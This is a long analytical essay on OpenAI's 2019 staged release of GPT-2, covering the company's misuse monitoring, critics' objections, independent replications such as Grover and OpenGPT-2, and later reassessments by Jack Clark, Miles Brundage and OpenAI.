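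OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 who seemed to understand little about machine learning. This discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI believed that press coverage of its original announcement had prompted it.

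By November the staff had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and a few explicit public plans for misuse, but they had not seen anyone writing code to carry out such plans. OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and concluded that the threat from the two lower tiers was less immediate than it had thought, which is probably the clearest thing it learned from waiting.

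OpenAI learned very little about the top tier, the state-sponsored hackers. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2. But such groups do not usually plan their operations on public forums, so OpenAI would have seen much the same thing whether or not one of them was using the model. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and it left the tracking of such groups to governments and specialist companies.

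This blind spot matters less to the release decision than one might expect, because a state could train its own model anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that its staged release would mainly affect people with low or middling skills, who were also the people it could watch.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI was watching people use the smaller models. The public was not using the full model before November, and afterwards anyone could run a private copy that OpenAI could not monitor. Yet Kreps and McCain later wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that OpenAI had delayed the full model so that "its use could be monitored". The monitoring could show that amateurs had done little with weaker versions. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that this might change once GPT-2's outputs needed less human supervision, or once someone built an interface simple enough for people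 without technical skill.

### Could any result have stopped the final release?

In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this plan. Outsiders seem to have treated the release as settled. On 24 October the think tank CNAS wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that it expected the release "any day now".

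OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. If a partner had found the full GPT-2 dangerous, the same would probably have been true of a model the public could already download, so it is hard to see what OpenAI could have discovered by then that would have made withholding GPT-2 worthwhile. OpenAI might have had grounds for a short delay if, say, a good detector had been weeks away. Otherwise it would have been withholding one of several sources of the same capability. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the research community "a test case of a full staged release process", so by the end the timetable served mainly as a demonstration.

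August is a better test of whether evidence could change the outcome. Nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2, although several groups had told OpenAI privately that they had replicated it. OpenAI said its survey results had made it more cautious, and its detectors fell well short of its own standard. It still released the 774-million-parameter model, citing the minimal evidence of misuse, the beneficial uses it had seen, and what it had learned from its partners and other researchers.

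In February, OpenAI had withheld the full model without evidence that anyone would misuse it, but by August it was ready to publish a larger model than it had yet released unless evidence of misuse turned up. Proof of actual harm might well have stopped it, but in November it went ahead even though Middlebury had shown that harm was possible. This readiness to release when it saw no actual harm is better evidence about Clark, who worked on the release throughout, than about Dario or Daniela Amodei.

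### What OpenAI recommended

Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations to other AI developers, all based on difficulties OpenAI had run into. One was to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against the harms, because they had found both hard to judge in advance. In effect, they were admitting that the seven factors listed in May didn't provide a method for reaching a decision. OpenAI had begun working on the problem in June with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations concerned with AI.

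Solaiman and colleagues also wanted better ways for outsiders to study the risks of unreleased models. Negotiating a separate agreement with every partner was slow, so they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as geneticists do with some genomic data. Adding partners would increase the chance of a leak or theft, but having too few would leave the study of powerful models to a small group. They worried about researchers who couldn't afford to train such models themselves.

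The last recommendation was that AI organisations should talk to one another before they publish. In February OpenAI had not known whether or when other laboratories would release something similar. Over the following months it tried to learn how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got, but largely failed because researchers usually keep unpublished work private. Without that information, a developer can't tell how long its own delay will last.

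## How researchers and other developers responded in 2019

OpenAI's staged release could work only if other people who could build GPT-2 cooperated. Most academics who work on language processing disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that they mostly thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for attention. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, set out both sides and couldn't decide between them. By the end of September, three groups had published models about as large as the full GPT-2, while several companies had held theirs back.

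### Was the danger exaggerated?

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of The Gradient, made the fullest case against secrecy in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict the materials and knowledge behind nuclear weapons, because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability and did little harm, which Zhang attributed to everyone knowing about it.

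That is a good argument for announcing GPT-2, as OpenAI did, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because people can learn that machines write plausible prose without running one themselves. Zhang answered that only specialists read OpenAI's blog, whereas artists and hobbyists who build things with open models reach a much wider public. The comparison with Photoshop also leaves out Brundage's point about scale, since a forger using Photoshop had to make each picture by hand.

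Zhang also thought GPT-2 wrote less well than the publicity suggested. He pointed out that a prompt about English-speaking unicorns hides nonsense that would stand out in an ordinary story. But Alec Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and Zhang added a correction admitting that the real ones were much closer to the hand-picked stories.

He conceded that a short delay might be wise even for a deceptive technology and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, so his position was closer to OpenAI's than the title of his letter implies. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the near-universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

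Other critics said that GPT-2 was too small an advance to be a new danger. The Next Web suggested that an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard prediction test by 0.8 points, so it must be dangerous now. The critics were right that the method was only a small advance, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, still called the text "astoundingly humanlike". A propagandist cares about the text, not how original the method is, and small improvements can eventually add up to a useful tool.

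### The charge of publicity

In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton described a Twitter argument in which the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using GPT-2's dangers as clickbait and Jack Clark defended the company. Lipton thought both might be partly right. He had considered fabricated text a real risk since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to win attention for immature work. He wrote that it had once got into the New York Times with the unsurprising finding that a system rewarded for the wrong thing will do the wrong thing.

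A reader objected that OpenAI had openly said it only wanted to buy time and start a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one. Howard defended the coverage. He said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by GPT-2, and he argued that showing something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology.

Shevlane explains why the charge was hard to avoid. A laboratory that calls its model dangerous because of a new capability is also claiming credit for that capability. University researchers already resented the attention companies' papers got, and OpenAI was raising capital at the time. On this account, any laboratory in OpenAI's position would have faced the same suspicion, even if it was sincere.

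The suspicion can still be useful. In a CNAS-supported 2019 article on publication norms, law professor Rebecca Crootof wanted companies to explain why they withhold something, so that outsiders can judge whether safety is a pretext. Brundage and colleagues had wanted the same in 2018. OpenAI explained its decision better than a company that keeps quiet about its models.

OpenAI certainly sought publicity, but that doesn't show that it withheld the model to get it. It spent months negotiating with partners, building detectors and watching forums, which a mere stunt wouldn't have required. That work is evidence against a mere stunt, but it isn't conclusive, because critics' accusations gave OpenAI a reason to look serious afterwards.

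### Access for academics

Zhang feared that other labs would copy OpenAI and end the custom of open publication, which had served the field well. He trusted OpenAI's results but pointed out that the company had earned that trust by publishing its earlier work.

Many researchers also thought it was their job to find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people would understand a model's good and bad uses only if many of them could try it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed but saw that if open testing shows a model is dangerous, "it's too late". Robin, the pseudonymous member of OpenAI's policy team, thought that AI researchers could help detect synthetic text but that they had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI needed disinformation experts for that question.

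Robin had a point, but OpenAI's four partner groups were very few for the job. In April 2019, a colleague of Cameron's on the policy team alarmed him by pointing out that OpenAI was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good release decisions. Yet OpenAI was turning away academics who wanted to study the model.

The complaint has continued since GPT-2. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own, though he grants that the safety reasons for restricting models are "not invalid".

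### Grover and the case for arming defenders

Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, was one of those who asked for access. He told Shevlane that OpenAI offered his group a demo of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or control over how the program picked its words. This was no use to the group because they wanted to study text that was harder to detect. With colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, they built their own model, Grover, between April and late May 2019.

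Grover resembled GPT-2, but its developers trained it only on news articles and details such as their headlines and web addresses. A user could therefore specify a headline and a publication and get a matching story, usually in fewer attempts than with GPT-2. Test readers rated Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also adapted Grover to detect machine-written news, which Zellers argued was the best defence. He said that if researchers couldn't study strong generators, they would be unable to respond when an adversary built one.

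Howard had made a similar argument in February. He expected the most serious attacks to come from foreign powers, which could afford to train their own models. Their targets couldn't, so he argued that withholding GPT-2 hindered defenders more than attackers.

This assumes that a model helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Another researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane asked Zellers to imagine handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that this would be a bad idea, but said researchers should be able to examine the guns to design better vests. That supports giving models to researchers, but not putting them online. Zellers also accepted that detectors help only if platforms use them and readers care about the result. OpenAI's own detectors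 were less accurate than it thought a platform would need.

At first Zellers released Grover roughly as his argument implied. His team published the smaller generators, the detectors and the training code, and gave the largest generator to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted them lightly, by looking up each applicant's name on Google. He thought the detectors were enough protection and would have been happy to publish everything, but some colleagues considered such models dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". The team published the largest generator in September, noting that several other large models were available by then.

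### Connor Leahy's change of mind

An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Howard estimated the cost. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor for a month on 8 graphics processors, and GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A server with 8 processors cost $7.34 an hour to rent, or about $5,300 a month. Ten servers would cost roughly $50,000, and he doubled that to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy 8 processors and do it for about $20,000.

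Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, paid far less. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money and about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. Google provided the computing, which he valued at around 43,000 dollars, through a programme that lends its specialised chips to researchers. He had never used those chips or a model of this type before. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need".

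Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and he found the project more attractive because OpenAI had withheld the model. Clark later acknowledged that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to replicate it. On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than the largest version OpenAI had released by then.

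OpenAI responded quickly, and Clark, Radford and Jeffrey Wu talked to Leahy for about an hour. Clark described how Russia had used disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. Leahy came away with a better opinion of OpenAI and more worried about misuse, but still inclined to publish. He changed his mind immediately after he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI laboratories to get used to taking their time before they had something truly dangerous, and that OpenAI had taken a first step towards that.

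In his 13 June essay, Leahy wrote that careers and market share can depend on being first, and that researchers shouldn't have to fear ridicule for delaying a release. Otherwise there would be "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions", according to extracts in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion of the episode on the forum LessWrong. So the argument that persuaded him came from outside OpenAI and concerned norms and competition between laboratories. By his account, Clark privately made the same argument about misuse that OpenAI had made in public.

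With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his model was much worse than GPT-2, so he had given up less than he thought. On three standard tests of perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Lower is better. In *Addendum* (2019), he judged his model less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought that he knew how to fix it and that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model. A commenter on LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic, and Leahy reportedly agreed, but a symbolic act was what Shlegeris had asked him for.

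### The Brown replication

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a working equivalent of the full GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version. On most tests, their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter model. They had wanted to study GPT-2 and to have an open version that researchers could compare later models against, but OpenAI hadn't given them access. They emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's makers and got no reply, and they didn't consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

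In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. They had replicated it with no experience of language modelling, so many others could too. They also repeated Zellers's point that such models are the best defence against one another. Their program was a modified version of Grover's, so the Grover team's partial release had made their full release easier.

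The students put the cost of their model at about $50,000, but they had used some $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. He also said Google had been generous because, for a while, models like GPT-2 were much easier to train on its chips than on those of its competitor NVIDIA, and every published replication was an advertisement for Google's chips. After the attention Leahy had drawn, however, the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly.

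The ease of replicating a model doesn't by itself justify publishing it. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them kept their models private. But staged release fails as soon as one capable group publishes its model. If six groups each have a one-in-five chance of publishing, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the person most optimistic about acting decides for everyone.

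The students' collection of web pages, OpenWebText, has probably mattered more than their model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that it had close to 500,000 downloads a month.

### Salesforce and NVIDIA

In September, researchers at Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. Critics had doubted that GPT-2 was much use to propagandists, because its output was hard to control. CTRL let users choose a style, including that of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Richard Socher, who helped make CTRL, had said in February that nobody needs AI to create fake news.

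The Salesforce researchers said publication would let others check their work and give defenders the tools they needed. In a companion paper, Socher and two colleagues also argued that the laboratory which trains a model is the wrong place to control it. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, but that adapting a comparable model to a new task could cost as little as $3, so a model's effects depend mostly on the people who adapt it. Robin of OpenAI used similar figures to argue the opposite. If training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, the laboratory's only chance to influence what happens next is its decision to publish. Robin's argument is stronger as long as few others can afford the training, but by that September this was no longer true of GPT-2.

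In August, NVIDIA announced Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Withholding the weights also suited NVIDIA because it sells chips, and anyone who wanted such a model would have to buy or rent a lot of them to train it. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with enough money could train one using NVIDIA's code.

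### The developers that followed OpenAI

Hugging Face, then a start-up making a conversational AI system, trained its own version of GPT-2 and wrote in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed, and that they expected OpenAI to release its model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, limited its public model to 345 million parameters to match what was already available. It thought people overemphasised the risk of fake news but deferred to "colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

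Most of this restraint was deference to OpenAI. Neither Hugging Face nor AI21 had concluded that its model was too dangerous to publish, and both set their limits by what others had already released, so their restraint was likely to end when OpenAI's did. Solaiman and colleagues still counted both companies among those with a "similarly cautious mindset".

Some larger companies continued to withhold models after OpenAI had released the full GPT-2. In January 2020 Google announced a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but did not release the weights, citing the challenges of safety and bias. A few weeks later Microsoft also withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to the risks of generated text, and believed that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" so that companies could no longer present every new model as harmless. He had an interest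 in believing this, and Shevlane couldn't get interviews with the people who built these models. Microsoft may also have withheld its model because it was valuable.

### The Partnership on AI

In early March 2019 OpenAI helped the Partnership on AI organise a dinner at which researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. They didn't agree, but one guest, a senior figure at a large laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to consider adding such a check.

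The Partnership then drew up a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before they publish, including why they might regret the publication a year later and how their work might have changed society in 20 years. The list was on the Partnership's website by April 2021. It is a guide to reflection and sets no threshold above which a researcher should hold something back.

Salesforce tried the questions out on CTRL. Its researchers wrote that they had sought outside review "rather than self-governance", but Shevlane found little outside review in practice. The Partnership's staff supplied the questions under a non-disclosure agreement, Salesforce answered them in private, and the staff received only a summary of its conclusions. The staff didn't recommend releasing the model or consult the Partnership's member organisations, and they asked Salesforce to make it clearer in its paper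 that the members hadn't been consulted. When Shevlane asked for the answers, Salesforce said they were confidential.

Solaiman and colleagues cite CTRL as an early trial of the Partnership's work. If so, the trial ended with Salesforce publishing a larger model than the one OpenAI was still withholding, without first speaking to OpenAI's policy team. Crootof had asked which body should weigh a model's risks, and whether it should be inside or outside the institution that made the model. The Partnership's questions left the decision with the developer.

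### Did practice change?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2. That was longer than the month or two some critics had predicted, but shorter than the nearly nine months OpenAI took to release the full model.

He thinks the structure of the field explains the result. Papers at one large machine-learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half had only university authors. A university can't easily stop its researchers from publishing, but a company has managers, lawyers and press officers who can. The events of 2019 fit this explanation fairly well, with Salesforce as the main exception. He also thinks OpenAI weakened its scheme by giving so few researchers access, since both the Grover team and the Brown students built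 their models after failing to get what they needed.

OpenAI chose an API for GPT-3 in 2020, but it used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. OpenAI had worried about surveillance, but users of the early versions found that they could use CLIP to steer programs that generate images, which Robin admitted had not been high on the company's list. This is a better example of learning from a staged release than most of what happened with GPT-2.

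Irene Solaiman, the first listed author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later described systems labelled "open" as lying on a long gradient, with some offering very little transparency (cited in *Open for Business*, 2023). In 2019 the argument had mostly been about whether OpenAI should publish the model, although OpenAI was already trying several arrangements between publishing and withholding it.

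OpenAI's reasons for publishing or withholding weights also changed. In 2019 it withheld weights over concerns about misuse. In October 2022 Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, in an email quoted by Willison (2026). He hoped to do so before a competitor did, to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. By February 2025 he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed (Willison, 2025).

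The 2019 argument about defenders also continues. In 2026 an open letter supporting open-weight models argued, as Zellers had, that a broad community of researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own response, as Willison noted.

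## Later verdicts on GPT-2 by the people involved

In June 2024, more than three years after leaving OpenAI, Clark reviewed the GPT-2 decision in *GPT2, Five Years On*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI. He described the essay as part of a reckoning with his own role, and it is much harsher than anything he said in 2019 or 2020.

By his account, OpenAI's staff had become obsessed with GPT-2. They were also studying how language models improve as developers make them larger, so GPT-2 made them think about the bigger models that could follow. OpenAI had only the first few models to withhold, but its staff were worried about the later ones too, which helps explain why it wrote so gravely about a program that made mistakes like giving unicorns four horns.

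### What became of the predictions

Clark reviewed the misuses listed in the February announcement (fake news, impersonation, faked posts, and spam and phishing) and concluded that all of them had happened. But most came "far later", with much better models, and they had so far mattered less than he expected. In his view the internet "still has integrity". The most disruptive use he could point to, which OpenAI hadn't listed, was people using language models to churn out low-grade content for money, without malice.

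He gave no figures, so the claim that the harm was mild is an impression from a founder of a company that sells such models. On the other hand, he was admitting that his own forecast had been wrong. The full GPT-2 had been free to download since November 2019, so if most of the misuse came only with better models, publishing it probably did little harm.

Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged the timing partly because its staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. He wrote that few groups, even among intelligence agencies, have as much skill and money as OpenAI. Misuse spread once people without technical skill had very simple interfaces, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's own Claude.ai. He saw the same pattern in synthetic images, where abuse rose after simple websites and easy-to-use versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared.

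This criticism fits the February announcement better than OpenAI's later work. Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, sorted possible misusers by skill in the final report of November 2019 and warned that a simple interface might change the threat. It is also hard to tell how much of the later misuse was due to the interface, because ChatGPT was much easier to use than GPT-2 but also ran on a much better model. Clark didn't try to separate the two effects. If the interface matters as much as he thought, releasing a free chat website requires more caution than releasing weights that few people know how to run, although the website's operator can see what its users are doing.

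### Evidence and backlash

Clark wrote that "strong claims demand strong evidence", and he thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to justify each misuse on its list, citing impersonation, for which it had none. He credited one study, which compared GPT-2's news stories with real ones, with giving the discussion some basis in fact. But Kreps and McCain ran that study in the summer of 2019, months after OpenAI had decided to withhold the model.

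Clark also thought withholding GPT-2 had backfired. People saw OpenAI break with a norm and wanted to correct for it, so they built and released their own models, including Grover, CTRL and the Brown students' OpenGPT-2. He suspected there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model.

The builders' statements at the time partly support him. The Grover team and the Brown students had both asked for access and not got what they needed, and Connor Leahy found the project more attractive because the model was secret. CTRL is weaker evidence, since Salesforce was building a model that users could steer, unlike GPT-2.

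But fewer replications would not have meant that fewer people had the model. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February, hardly anyone would have needed to replicate it, because the original would have been available. The replications shortened the delay, but they didn't give the public a comparable model any earlier than immediate publication would have. The backlash is a better argument about later releases, because a developer that annoys the people who can copy its work may get less cooperation from them when it has something more dangerous to withhold.

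### The cost of training GPT-2

Clark's last argument against withholding the model was that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so quickly in half a decade. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be conservative. He put the cost in 2024 at $250, thanks to cheaper computing and better algorithms, and doubled that to $500. This is a 200-fold fall, although he claimed only that training had become "more than a hundred times cheaper".

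Clark called the 2024 figure napkin math, but a later figure comes from an actual training run. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched GPT-2's performance for about $73 with nanochat, his open-source training program. His run took just over three hours on a single server with eight NVIDIA processors. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy put the original cost at $43,000, for 32 of Google's specialised chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years.

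Karpathy's 2019 figure comes from a Reddit thread and a model card (a published description of a model), which he cites in nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, rather than from OpenAI's accounts. "Matched" here refers only to scores on CORE, which combines 22 tests of a model's abilities. The new model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scored 0.2565, according to the leaderboard on nanochat's project page. CORE doesn't measure whether readers would believe a model's news stories, which was OpenAI's worry.

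In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) recommended Clark's essay and added that anyone could now train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20. A week earlier, in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, he had reported that price for the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, so it is misleading to compare it with the cost of the full model in 2019.

Clark's estimate implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year, and Karpathy's implies about 2.5, which is close enough to make the trend believable. It is harder to say what the trend implies for a release decision. OpenAI claimed only that it could delay GPT-2's circulation, not prevent it for good. At Karpathy's rate, the cost of training would have roughly halved during the nine months of the staged release, from $43,000 to about $21,500. But students cut the delay short by replicating GPT-2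 in 2019, which they could do because Google gave them the computing for free, not because training had become cheaper.

If nobody had ever published the model and money were the only obstacle to training it, a fraudster with $1,000 to spend would have had to wait until about 2023, assuming the price fell at the same rate. Four years would be a useful delay if people used it to prepare. The falling price is therefore a strong argument against trying to control a given level of capability permanently, but a weaker one against holding back a new model for its first year or two, when copying it is most expensive.

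### Monitoring and regulation

Clark remained confident in one proposal from OpenAI's February announcement, that governments should track more closely how AI was spreading, how it was affecting society and how quickly its capabilities were improving. He listed what he had done to advance it since, including arguing for more money for NIST, the American standards agency, and helping to get the Anthropic teams that study the dangers and social effects of the company's models to produce better evidence for the public. He reasoned that people who disagree about AI policy often disagree about how fast particular capabilities will arrive, and that better measurements would help whichever side turned out to be right.

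He had become much more doubtful about stronger measures, such as licensing AI developers, making it harder to release large open-source models, or halting AI development worldwide for a time. He argued that governments rarely give back powers, so a rule based on a mistaken forecast may outlast the forecast. He saw people, himself included, making the same kind of confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3 that OpenAI had made about GPT-2, and wondered whether they were repeating the mistake. Yet he also wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected, and he didn't resolve the conflict.

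These doubts are mainly about governments, so they are limited evidence about releases. A company that withholds its own model can reverse that decision at any time, as OpenAI did in stages during 2019. Clark could, without contradiction, oppose a licensing law because it would be hard to repeal and still want Anthropic to withhold a model that worried him.

### OpenAI and Miles Brundage disagree

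OpenAI gave its own verdict in early 2025 in a statement of its principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers can learn little from ordinary use of today's systems and can only practise for the jump by treating them "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

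OpenAI now expected gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in steps and learning about safety from their use. OpenAI also called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people who expected a sudden jump saw it as bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

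OpenAI seems to have edited the passage on GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version with "disproportionate" caution and "didn't release the model", where the current text has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". If he copied it accurately, OpenAI softened the judgment and corrected an error, since it had released the full model within nine months.

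Miles Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, replied on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that no part of the release had depended on staff expecting a sudden jump, as had been claimed.

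The documents from 2019 support OpenAI on one point, since they show that the company presented GPT-2 partly as a practice case. It is fair to describe that as treating a weak model as if it were a dangerous one.

The public statements of OpenAI and Jack Clark don't support the explanation that the company withheld GPT-2 because it expected AI to improve in sudden jumps. OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that it expected safety concerns to grow over time, which is consistent with gradual progress. That June, Clark told Congress that people's control over what such models write was still limited but would improve with further research, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In 2024 he described staff who saw GPT-2 as one point on a curve, which also suggests that they expected steady improvement. A company can practise for riskier models while expecting gradual progress. Some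 people at OpenAI may have privately expected a jump, but the company didn't give that as a reason for withholding the model.

Brundage is right about the period from May to November. OpenAI published a larger model at each step, looked for misuse and reported what it found. Each model was only two to three times the size of the one before. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. The GPT-2 release came closer to this pattern than many later ones.

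But "100% consistent" is too strong. OpenAI announced no plan for a staged release until May. The two releases also differ because OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT if something goes wrong, but it could not recall GPT-2's weights.

Mowshowitz defends the caution of 2019. He argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. He doesn't address the fact that OpenAI couldn't turn off a version of GPT-2 after publishing it. By the time OpenAI learned how people used one version, it could only decide whether to publish the next. Mowshowitz also argues that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. This is a better test of the 2019 release, because OpenAI never said what would have made it stop.

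Brundage also feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, which he called very dangerous for advanced systems. OpenAI didn't explicitly set that standard. It wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might one day limit a model to trusted users. Still, when a company attributes its past caution to a mistaken theory, it becomes harder for its staff to argue for caution again. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

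OpenAI's account of ChatGPT leaves out the worry that a release will push rivals to hurry. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT mainly set off a surge of interest and spending on AI and brought OpenAI capital and attention. Someone who expected perfectly gradual progress could have objected to the release for that reason.

### Dario Amodei and the other founders

Dario Amodei seems to have said very little in public since leaving OpenAI about whether it was right to withhold GPT-2, though he has discussed the model itself. In an interview published by Fortune (2023), he said that making GPT-2 and GPT-3 had convinced a group at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not make them safe. That September he discussed GPT-2's unexpected abilities with the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (2023). His fullest explanation of the release is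 still the one he gave Seabrook in 2019, that a piece of writing is no longer proof that a human was involved.

Anthropic's co-founders remembered the release fondly in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published. The transcript doesn't name the speakers. One called the launch "a fun time", and one described it as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they had done together before founding Anthropic, a much larger thing of the same kind. A co-founder also recalled using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications, to which Amodei replied with something like "Yes."

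Anthropic's founders built the company on a reputation for safety, so they have a reason to remember GPT-2 as the start of its history. Still, the conversation suggests that they aren't embarrassed by the episode. One speaker said the deepest lesson of the past ten years was that an apparent consensus is often just herd behaviour, and that betting against it is worthwhile even for someone who is right only half the time. The kind of ridicule OpenAI met in 2019 would probably not deter someone who thinks this way. Clark drew a very different lesson in his essay, where he treated the hostile reaction as a drawback that he and his colleagues should have foreseen.

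### Would Clark do it again?

In 2019 Clark wanted the staged release of GPT-2 to set a precedent, and in 2020 he said he would still release it in stages, after more research on bias and misuse. By 2024 he was using it mainly as a warning about overconfidence. He did not say that OpenAI should have published everything in February 2019, and he did not rule out withholding a model on better evidence. But he would probably now want experimental evidence for each danger he named, and would expect other developers to react. Because his view of the decision has changed, it is a poor guide to what he would do today with a model whose dangers were as speculative.

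The 2020 interview may be a better guide than the essay to how he would have handled ChatGPT in 2022. He wrote the essay a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and some of its main arguments depend on what had happened since, such as the effect of simple interfaces and the fall in training costs. He couldn't have known any of that when he gave the interview.

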